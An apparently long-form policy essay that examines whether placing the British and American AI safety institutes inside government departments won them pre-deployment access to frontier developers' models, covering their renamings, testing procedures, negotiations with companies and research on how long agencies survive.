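# Whether closeness to ministers gave AI safety institutes influence and access to laboratories

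## The British and American institutes, their place in government and what access means

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities and reports its findings to government and to the companies that built them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

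The institutes mostly study the products of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The term "frontier" has no precise boundary. In its first year, the British institute chose systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general-purpose tasks, and it used the computing power used in training as a rough guide for identifying them. It acknowledged that this method could miss other risky systems.

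Governments most want to examine a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix a fault or delay the release. This requires pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside tester to examine an unreleased model. Neither the British nor the American institute can demand it. Both are part of government departments, and both began with strong backing from the top of government. People who study the institutes disagree about whether that closeness helped them get access to developers' models, and about what its drawbacks were.

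### Two bodies, six names

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that Rishi Sunak's government assembled in mid-2023 to evaluate frontier models. On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a broad remit, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, and a first task of building the means to test new models before their launch. In the same announcement, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, promised that a US AI Safety Institute would work with the British one "in lockstep".

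Elizabeth Kelly became the American institute's first director in February 2024, and the institute was first renamed in June 2025, according to a project wiki's entry on the *US AI Safety Institute*. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American innovation policy, reported that the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities. The centre was renamed again after an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella described the agencies' confusion over the order in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By late October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*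 (2026) called "recently renamed".

| Country | Name | Dates | Parent department | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | Mid-2023 to 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Rishi Sunak |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 to 14 February 2025 | DSIT | Rishi Sunak, then Keir Starmer from July 2024 |
| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Since 14 February 2025 | DSIT | Keir Starmer; Andy Burnham by September 2026 |
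| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Joe Biden, then Donald Trump from January 2025 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Commerce Department, through NIST | Donald Trump |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | Commerce Department, through NIST | Donald Trump |

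From here on, "the UK institute" and "the US centre" stand for the two bodies under all their names since November 2023.

The institutes' legal form matters more than their names. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so it is part of the ministry and has no separate legal existence. Ministers can rename, merge or close a directorate without a vote in Parliament. An arm's-length body, however, is funded by ministers but not directed by them day to day. Many such bodies also have a statutory footing, which means that an act of the legislature lays down their existence, duties or powers, and only the legislature can take these away.

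The US centre belongs to NIST, the federal agency for measurement science, which answers to the commerce secretary. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, calls the centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. But the department's own account, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), says the centre held its role "under the direction of Secretary Howard Lutnick".

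Neither institute's legal form gives it the power to compel developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute depends on developers' goodwill, and that only new legislation could change that. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's job is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. A developer may decline or leave such an access agreement without breaking the law.

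### How a pre-deployment test runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, gives the fullest public description of what access involves. The details have probably changed since, but the outline still helps in judging what a grant of access is worth.

Staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before a model arrives, because its release date may be close and leave little time for checking later. They also measure how people or existing models do on the same tasks, so that they can interpret the new model's score.

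The testers start with automated tests once the developer gives them access to the model. The model answers sets of questions in areas such as biology and chemistry, and another language model marks the answers against criteria that human experts wrote. In other tests the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a series of steps by itself. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent must break into a target computer system and find a hidden item. Running the tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.

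If the automated results suggest a worrying advance on earlier models, people adjust prompts by hand, devise new ways around the model's safeguards and bring in some specialists to probe it. This takes a further one to two weeks. A large jump in ability calls for the most expensive methods, which can take several weeks. These include full red teaming, in which experts pose as someone seeking harmful help, and sometimes trials that compare people using the model with people using only an internet search. The institute described this graduated approach as an ideal it was still working towards.

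After testing, the testers report to the developer, ideally before the release, and the developer decides what to do. The institute did not regard a test as a certificate because it thought the science was too young to say confidently that any system is safe.

### Who controls the institutes

Closeness to ministers can mean anything from informal contact to direct control, so this section uses a narrower term, ministerial embedding. It means placing a body inside a government department, so that ministers or their equivalents choose its head, set its priorities and control its budget. We can check for it by asking who appoints the head, who sets priorities, who controls the budget and who can stop publication. The Bank of England, an independent central bank, is a reasonable comparison because, like the British institute, it is a public body with many technical experts.

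People have moved between Downing Street and the top jobs at Britain's AI Security Institute, which lists its leaders without stating who appointed them. Its director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new post and included tributes from Burnham and the AI minister. These ties suggest that ministers may have influenced the appointments, but they do not prove that a minister picked any of the leaders, and civil service law requires open competition for most posts.

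The executive's control is plainer in Washington. A director of the US centre took up the post in April 2026 and lost it within days, ABC News reported. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. A post with a protected term does not turn over that fast. The governor of the Bank of England is also a political appointee, appointed by the monarch on ministers' advice, but serves a single eight-year term, and the law allows removal only on narrow grounds such as unfitness or bankruptcy.

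Politicians set priorities for both institutes, but the US commerce secretary controls more of the detail. Sunak's government wrote the UK institute's original mission, and the institute's staff then chose which risks to test for, judging where the harm could be greatest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that widening the remit beyond security research would need "a conscious political decision". In the United States, NIST said in May 2026 that the centre had renegotiated earlier agreements with developers to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. The centre's current tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is more a trade policy aim than a scientific one.

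The centre's staff may now also answer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to an office there. The account is credible but thinly documented, because both officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. By comparison, the Treasury sets the Bank of England's inflation target each year, and a committee at the Bank decides the interest rate needed to meet it. Ministers cannot dictate that decision except under a reserve power for extreme circumstances.

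The UK institute reports funding of £66 million a financial year, with "long-term resourcing commitments". That money comes through DSIT, and a commitment by one government does not bind the next. The US centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British sum. Congress votes NIST's money, so the secretary has less control over the budget than a British minister does. The Bank of England funds its policy work through a levy on banks and other lenders under an act of Parliament, so it does not compete with hospitals and schools in the yearly spending round.

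In practice, the two institutes differ most in what they publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration told the US centre to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Since the reported order, the centre has still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, open for comment until 22 February 2027. The halt therefore seems to apply to findings about leading models, especially American ones, and not to guidance on method.

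The White House has kept its own testing rules private as well. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

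The UK institute has continued to publish. In the second half of 2026 it released a comparison of the hacking skills of open and closed models, and on 30 November it posted a letter from its two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). But its freedom to publish depends on custom and ministers' tolerance, because a directorate has no legal right to publish against its department's wishes. The Bank of England, by contrast, has a legal duty to publish its interest-rate decisions and the minutes of the meetings that produced them.

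By this measure both institutes are deeply embedded. Compared with the central bank, they lack insulation, which is the degree to which law, fixed terms or secure funding protect a body from changes in political priorities. The Bank's case also shows that an insulated body can still have a good deal of ministerial involvement.

### Access is not influence

Access varies along several dimensions, and a developer can allow a lot on one and little on another, though announcements tend to treat access as something a tester either has or lacks.

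Access varies in which models testers see, how early they see them and how long they keep them. A developer may provide every major release or only a selection it chooses. It has time to change a model that testers receive months before launch, but if the model arrives in the final days, there is time for little more than a note. On the timetable above, one week is too short for expert red teaming. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House. A full round of automated testing, including the report, takes less time than that.

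The value of access also depends on which version of the model testers receive. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top. Testers who work with all those safeguards in place learn how well they hold, but may learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. The UK institute therefore asked for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also wanted technical talks with the developer's staff and access to the company's internal test results. American testers get at least some of this access. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

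Published figures seldom show these distinctions. NIST announced in May 2026 that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. The total does not separate tests done before release from those done after, or show how long the testers had.

Even complete access is only a means to influence. An institute influences a developer when its testing leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as strengthening a safeguard or postponing a launch. It influences government when its work changes what ministers and officials decide, for instance on legislation, spending or security. A company may give testers full access and then ignore their report, while a minister may act on work that needed nobody's permission. For example, GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. The UK institute found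 that it and another Chinese model performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The Chinese developers had no chance to refuse the tests, and the finding is obviously useful to a security ministry.

People disagree about whether embedding the institutes in government gave them access or either form of influence, and about what drawbacks it had. Some argue that a prime minister's or president's backing persuaded developers to give access to their models and made officials listen. Others put more weight on the risk that whoever can lend an institute authority can also rename, redirect or silence it, and they conclude that a body with powers in law would do better. A third group argues that developers grant access for their own reasons, such as useful testing or a better reputation, and that the institute's place in government explains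 little.

These are hard to separate with only two cases. Both institutes were embedded in government from the start, so nobody can see how the same staff with the same money would have fared at arm's length. The only available comparisons are between the two countries, between periods of stronger and weaker political backing, and with testers that have no minister behind them, such as the American nonprofits that Cavanaugh and Camilleri see as growing competition for the UK institute. The American centre's reported accountability to the White House has already split opinion. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

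## The case that closeness to ministers opened the laboratories

Three leading AI companies promised in 2023 to let British officials examine their models early, although no law required it, and two of them signed agreements with the US centre in August 2024. People who credit ministerial embedding for this access reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers had no duty to share unreleased models with a government.
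2. They shared them in exchange for things that only the centre of government offers: public standing, information about threats that the security services hold, and a hearing on future rules.
3. A body at arm's length from ministers could not have offered these things.

If all three premises are true, the institutes got access to the laboratories because they were placed inside government departments. Parts of the argument come from the people who built the UK institute. The AI Security Institute lists "Backing from No. 10", the prime minister's office, among its resources, alongside its funding and computing power. Rishi Sunak said in an interview in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that checking the companies' work "is the job of democratic institutions". Most of the evidence, however, concerns how the companies came to make their promises.

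### Three chief executives in Downing Street

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account. After talking about the economy, Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that November and got each of them to agree that a new British task force could test their latest models before release. No other country had such an agreement at the time.

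The official record of the meeting, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes a more modest commitment. In this joint statement by Sunak and the three executives, the companies agreed to "work closely" with the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The statement does not mention access to models.

On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that meant. According to TIME, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details.

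The officials then asked for the model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. The companies refused. They feared that other governments would make the same demand, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft. Officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

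The tests would run on the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

These negotiations are some of the best evidence of what closeness to a prime minister could and could not achieve. Sunak's personal request produced an agreement in principle at a single meeting. But his officials could not get the weights even while he took a close interest, and they concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them.

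### The Taskforce and the Bletchley text

Sunak's government named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce on 18 June 2023. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled the team on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and gave it the same "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. The announcement also repeated the promise of early or priority access, this time specifically for the Taskforce.

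The Taskforce had very few people who could have used that access. Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the technology department employed one AI researcher when he arrived. The testers had no reputation yet, so when the companies promised access to their models in May 2023, they were probably responding to the prime minister or to their own wish to look responsible.

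The second set of promises came at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's chair, lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union joined them. They "recognised the importance of" governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and acknowledged that tests for dangerous abilities should take place before and after release.

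No company promises in this statement to hand over a model. Governments accept a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries". Read literally, that gives the United States the leading role for eight of the ten companies and France the leading role for Mistral. Britain's best claim is to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The statement adds that a country where a model is in use remains responsible for protecting its own citizens, which gave Britain some basis for testing American models.

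In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the summit's outcome "a historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together. Infosecurity Magazine (2023) reported that eight companies had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models, and Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit for Sunak, also counted eight. The magazine's list omits xAI, which the official text includes.

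Company leaders welcomed the new institute in vague terms. Altman praised the contribution it could make to the science of measuring risk, and Amodei stressed "government capacity to measure and monitor" models. In the statements the UK government published at the launch, several executives looked forward to working with the institute, but none mentioned giving it an unreleased model. Bletchley is therefore weaker evidence for the exchange argument than Sunak's presentation suggests. The June promise covered only three companies, but it did include access.

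### Washington's slower route

Altman and Amodei met American officials at the White House on 4 May 2023, almost three weeks before the Downing Street meeting. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google also attended. The officials included Vice President Kamala Harris, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (White House, 2023).

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with one another. They did not promise to give a government tester access to their models, and the US government had no AI safety institute to receive them.

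Harris announced the US institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day before Sunak launched the UK's. Kelly, the US institute's first director, came from Biden's White House, where she had advised on economic policy, so the American body also had a personal link to the top of government.

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each, the US centre would get access to the company's major new models before and after their release. The centre and the company would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The centre planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

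These terms were more precise than Sunak's "early or priority access" because they specified access to major models before release. But the announcement did not define a major model, guarantee testers a minimum amount of time or set a penalty for a company that withdrew.

The order of events suggests that political prestige alone did not produce the access. The White House has more prestige than Downing Street and governs the country where most of these companies are based, yet its agreements came more than a year after Sunak's. The Americans may have asked for something different in 2023, or they may have first needed a team that could receive a model, although Britain had obtained a promise with hardly any team. In either case, a specific request seems to have mattered as much as the office of the person making it.

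### Who moved between Downing Street and the institute

The dates of the leaders' posts help in judging what the UK institute's ties to Downing Street could have achieved.

| Person | Posts close to the prime minister | Posts at the UK institute or its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary as Taskforce chair, from June 2023 | Taskforce chair from June 2023; chair of the institute since November 2023 |
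| Henry de Zoete | Cabinet Office board member, 2020 to 2024; Sunak's AI adviser, 2023 to July 2024 | Director since August 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Prime minister's AI adviser, August 2025 to September 2026; security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce since then | Joined October 2023; chief technology officer from 2024 to September 2026; vice-chair since then |

De Zoete's career is the clearest case. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he led Britain's approach to AI under Sunak, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute. He had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and run digital campaigning for Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that a Labour government nevertheless brought him back in March 2026 as a part-time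 adviser on AI and investment. The department said the appointment followed civil service rules but did not say whether it had advertised the job. Five months later he became the institute's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

Leung came from a laboratory, having led the governance team at OpenAI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) dates her Downing Street post to 15 August 2025. She reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and split her time between No. 10 and the institute. The Cabinet Office said she was giving up both full-time posts because of personal circumstances.

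These careers show that the institute has had people who could reach a prime minister, but they are weaker evidence of how it first won access. Leung joined four months after Sunak announced the companies' promise and became a prime minister's adviser two years after it. Hogarth was also appointed after the promise. De Zoete may have been involved, but Trendall gives only the year 2023 for his post under Sunak, so it is unclear whether he had started by the May meeting.

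The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister on the organisation chart. Its website still lists it under DSIT, but Andy Burnham's government broke up that department in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* placed the institute in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, which the government published two days later, gave the location more precisely as the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains No. 10. The 17-day loss of early access came that autumn, after the move, which suggests that closeness to a prime minister does not secure access by itself.

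### No duty, but some pressure

The evidence largely supports the premise that developers had no duty to share their models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament, said that the institute was "not a regulator", would share information with companies voluntarily and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. That had not changed by November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote.

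Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and the results of their own safety tests. The order gave the government a right to this information but not to the models themselves. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Companies with no duty to grant access may still be under pressure to do so. In the speech that announced the access, Sunak also said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Labour went into the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. A developer that expected a law might well cooperate in the hope of shaping it or showing that it was unnecessary. Ministers contribute to this pressure, since governments propose most laws. But the threat would work just as well if the testers belonged to some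 other public body.

### What the companies may have received

The executives could plausibly have agreed in exchange for benefits from the government, but none of these accounts of the founding describes a bargain. TIME reports that Sunak asked and the executives agreed. The exchange is inferred from what the government had to offer, and the evidence differs for each of the three supposed benefits.

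Sunak could offer the companies prestige. Their executives posed for photographs with him before the meeting and left with invitations to a summit of world leaders. This presumably helped Anthropic, which was two years old and wanted governments to take it seriously. But prestige is only a motive, and the companies do not give it as a reason for sharing models in their public statements.

The evidence is better for threat information, although it points to expertise more than to secrets. According to the founding paper, only governments can test models for national security risks, because the work requires "very sensitive knowledge". The institute's advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI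 officer, had taken charge of the institute in 2025. He stayed until de Zoete replaced him.

Little of what security specialists know goes directly into the tests. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask a model about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If the model can design advanced experiments on the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one. Security specialists can help to choose a good substitute and to judge whether an answer would really help an attacker. The company then learns where its safeguards fail. Xander Davies, who leads a team at the institute that attacks models' safeguards, said in The Star that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and "actually strengthen their system with us". This benefits developers, but it does not show that the security services gave companies intelligence about actual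 plots.

In October 2024 the Biden administration also directed the US centre to work with the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, on classified evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreements two months earlier, so the order is evidence only of what a body embedded in government could offer later.

The best-documented benefit to the laboratories was a chance to be heard on future rules. In the joint statement of 24 May 2023, the executives agreed to cooperate with the Taskforce and to work with the government so that its approach to AI kept up with the pace of innovation. The same meeting therefore covered both testing and regulation. Only ministers could offer the laboratories this chance, since the institute, according to its founding paper, "will not determine government regulation".

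If the companies did want influence over the rules, the outcome suits them, because Britain still has no law that obliges them to share a model. Ministers may have reached that position without persuasion. Hogarth's progress report of May 2024 described a strategy in which the government already regarded "premature or excessively broad regulation" as a danger to innovation.

### Did the testers have to sit in a department?

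The least supported claim is that an arm's-length body could not have offered the same things. Its defenders can cite the founding paper's argument about sensitive knowledge, and Leung, who told TIME that only governments can legitimately make the big decisions about AI. But both arguments concern the state as a whole, which includes public bodies outside ministries.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation is an arm's-length statutory body whose security inspectors handle classified material. The founding paper cites nuclear power, cybersecurity and food safety as sectors with established ways of passing sensitive information to public authorities. The nuclear example shows that a body outside a ministry can keep secrets. But nuclear inspectors can demand what they need by law, so the example does not show that such a body could have persuaded Anthropic or OpenAI to share a model voluntarily.

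Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell each other, so the founding paper also suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" and pass on safety information where appropriate. That role does not depend on a minister. An arm's-length body could fill it too, and companies might find it easier to confide in one.

A larger weakness is that the argument does not separate the prime minister's request from the testers' place in government. Sunak made the request himself, but he could have asked the companies to open their models to a body with its own board and a fixed-term head, and still have offered them the summit and a chance to be heard on regulation. The disputes that followed were about model weights, logs and theft. The published accounts do not show that the companies cared which part of government employed the testers.

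Staff with industry contacts would also have helped any testing body. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and the institute recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people did not need ministers to give them their contacts among the developers or the expertise to speak to them as technical equals.

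Distance from ministers may even help. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes turning the UK institute into a regulator, arguing that this would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". The paper's concern is enforcement powers, not ministers, but if developers give the institute access to their models because they regard it as independent, closer ties to Downing Street could put them off.

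A more modest version of the premise, about speed, is easier to defend. An arm's-length body might have won the same access, but one set up by statute would probably have missed the Bletchley summit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science and has its own act of Parliament, took almost two years from its announcement in February 2021 to its formal start in January 2023. The Taskforce had its money in April 2023 and a chair in June, and by November it had become the institute. That difference in speed is a good argument for starting inside a department, but not for the institute remaining in one three years later.

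### What a promise to a prime minister costs

Critics of the exchange argument can accept that Sunak obtained the promises but doubt their value. An executive who agrees to a prime minister's request gets publicity and goodwill at once, while the burden comes later and depends on details that nobody has settled. The June 2023 promise did not specify models or dates, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

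In *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Morrison reported asking all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, and it expressed support for Sunak without answering the question. A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). The later refusal to share model weights showed that the companies would decide what the promise covered.

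A voluntary arrangement may also shape the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* draws on interviews with people who evaluate AI models, many of whom thought that current methods suited companies better than regulators or the public. Irving acknowledged part of the difficulty when he told TIME that his institute wants to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". On this view, a promise that is easy to make could be worse than none, because it lets a government announce that it is checking the companies while they control the terms.

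Hogarth offered a partial reply in his May 2024 report, writing that the institute had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing since Bletchley. As chair he had an interest in saying so, but what officials obtained also gives the reply some support. They used the vague promise as a starting point for negotiation, and within months they won specific concessions on logs and testers' anonymity. They also got much less access than they had asked for, but enough for the tests they had planned.

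Publicity also made it harder for the companies to back out. Sunak had named the three companies in front of the technology industry, and their leaders then appeared at a summit devoted to AI safety. A company that later refused all access would have had to explain itself to journalists and perhaps to legislators who were considering binding rules. The companies could still give less access than people expected without attracting much notice, because the public did not know what the companies had agreed to.

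Sunak lost office in July 2024, thirteen months after his speech. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic still gave the institute models to test before release. A promise that depended only on his personal attention would probably have lapsed. The companies may have felt bound to the British government as a whole, as defenders of embedding would expect, but they would have behaved the same way if they simply found the tests useful.

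## The case for an institute at arm's length, with powers set in law

Sunak's departure did not end early testing, but nothing obliged his successors to keep asking for models or the companies to keep supplying them. The case for an institute at arm's length starts from that weakness. If ministers control the testers, serious testing may last only as long as ministers care about it, and their interest can fade after an election, a reshuffle or a round of trade talks.

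Putting an institute at arm's length would make it harder for ministers to redirect its testers, and legal powers would let the testers examine a model even if its developer refused. An institute can have either without the other, though people often treat them as a single remedy. Most proposals so far offer only one of the two.

### A promise that ministers cannot easily break

Economists and political scientists call this a problem of credible commitment. A government may mean to keep a promise, but others will discount it if they can see that the government would later gain by breaking it. They have more reason to believe the promise when breaking it would take a long time or harm the government.

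Central banks are the standard example. A government that sets interest rates itself can promise low inflation, but before an election it will want to cut rates, because cheaper borrowing raises output and employment for a while. Workers and firms expect this and build higher inflation into wages and prices, so the country gets higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in 1977. A government can make its promise more believable by handing the decision to a central bank whose governor it cannot easily dismiss.

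In AI testing, the promise is that the state will keep testing frontier models and reporting what it finds, even when the results are inconvenient. A minister courting a company's investment in data centres may not welcome a report on the faults of its newest model. If developers expect ministers to lose interest, they have less reason to assign engineers to give testers secure access. Researchers also have less reason to leave better-paid jobs for an institute that may be doing something else in two years.

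The comparison with central banks fails in two ways. A central bank has legal powers, so it can change its interest rate without commercial banks' permission. The UK institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, so insulating it from ministers without giving it new powers would protect little more than its freedom to ask for access. A central bank also has its own income, while an AI institute has no obvious source of money except the taxpayer. Parliament could impose a levy on developers, but the institute would then depend financially on the companies it tests.

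A more basic objection is that a government with the power to abolish an independent body has not fully committed itself, because outsiders must still trust it to leave the body alone. Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, say the commitment problem is then "relocated", not solved. The value of insulation therefore depends partly on whether insulated bodies last longer in practice.

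### How long government agencies last

Government agencies seem to close more often than scholars once thought. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed, but it included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, and so missed any that opened and closed in between.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected for this by listing 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 of them (59 per cent, although the article prints 62 per cent) had closed.

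Lewis then used a Cox model, a statistical method that compares the agencies that closed at a given age with those that survived it, to find what raised or lowered the risk of closure in any year. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The risk rose most, more than tripling, when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both.

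The US centre started in the riskier group, since the Commerce Department set it up without an act of Congress, and the presidency then changed party. But Lewis's figures do not apply to it directly, because he left out research bodies. He also did not count an agency as closed if the government had only renamed it or moved it whole, so by his definition the centre has survived.

In a second article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) asked which protections help agencies survive. He used nearly the same set of agencies, whose median lifetime was ten years, and modelled how long each would last given its initial features. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years than those created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty.

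Control over money seems to have mattered more. Some American agencies, including the Federal Reserve's board of governors, are exempt from normal White House review of their budget requests. Lewis's estimates imply that this exemption multiplied an agency's expected lifetime by about four, compared with about 1.6 for creation by statute and 1.5 for a head with a fixed term. The figure for fixed terms is statistically weak. The same agencies also tended to have several of these protections, so their effects are hard to separate.

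Lewis's explanation is that Congress seldom closes agencies whose work it likes, and that opinion shifts more slowly in Congress than in the White House. An agency that presidents cannot easily steer therefore stays closer to what Congress wants. Lewis assumed this link and did not measure it. Congress may also have given the strongest protection to agencies that already had broad support and would have lasted anyway. Lewis controlled for the agencies' type of work and for divided government at their creation, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

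Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 closed. They expected political change to have a large effect on closures but found one close to zero. A body created by a government with very different views was no more likely to close than any other, although right-leaning governments closed more bodies in general. The result is surprising because one would expect legal protection to be worth less in Britain than in America. A party with a majority in the House of Commons rarely faces another institution that can block it for long, so British governments can usually change the law more easily than American ones.

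The body's purpose made more difference. In any given year, regulators were about half as likely to be closed as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies whose main purpose was to supply expertise were about a quarter less likely to be closed than the representative bodies, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The UK institute is much closer to an expert adviser than to a regulator, so the better-supported finding about regulators may not apply to it. Classifying the bodies also depended partly on judgement. The two researchers first sorted them separately and agreed on 76 per cent.

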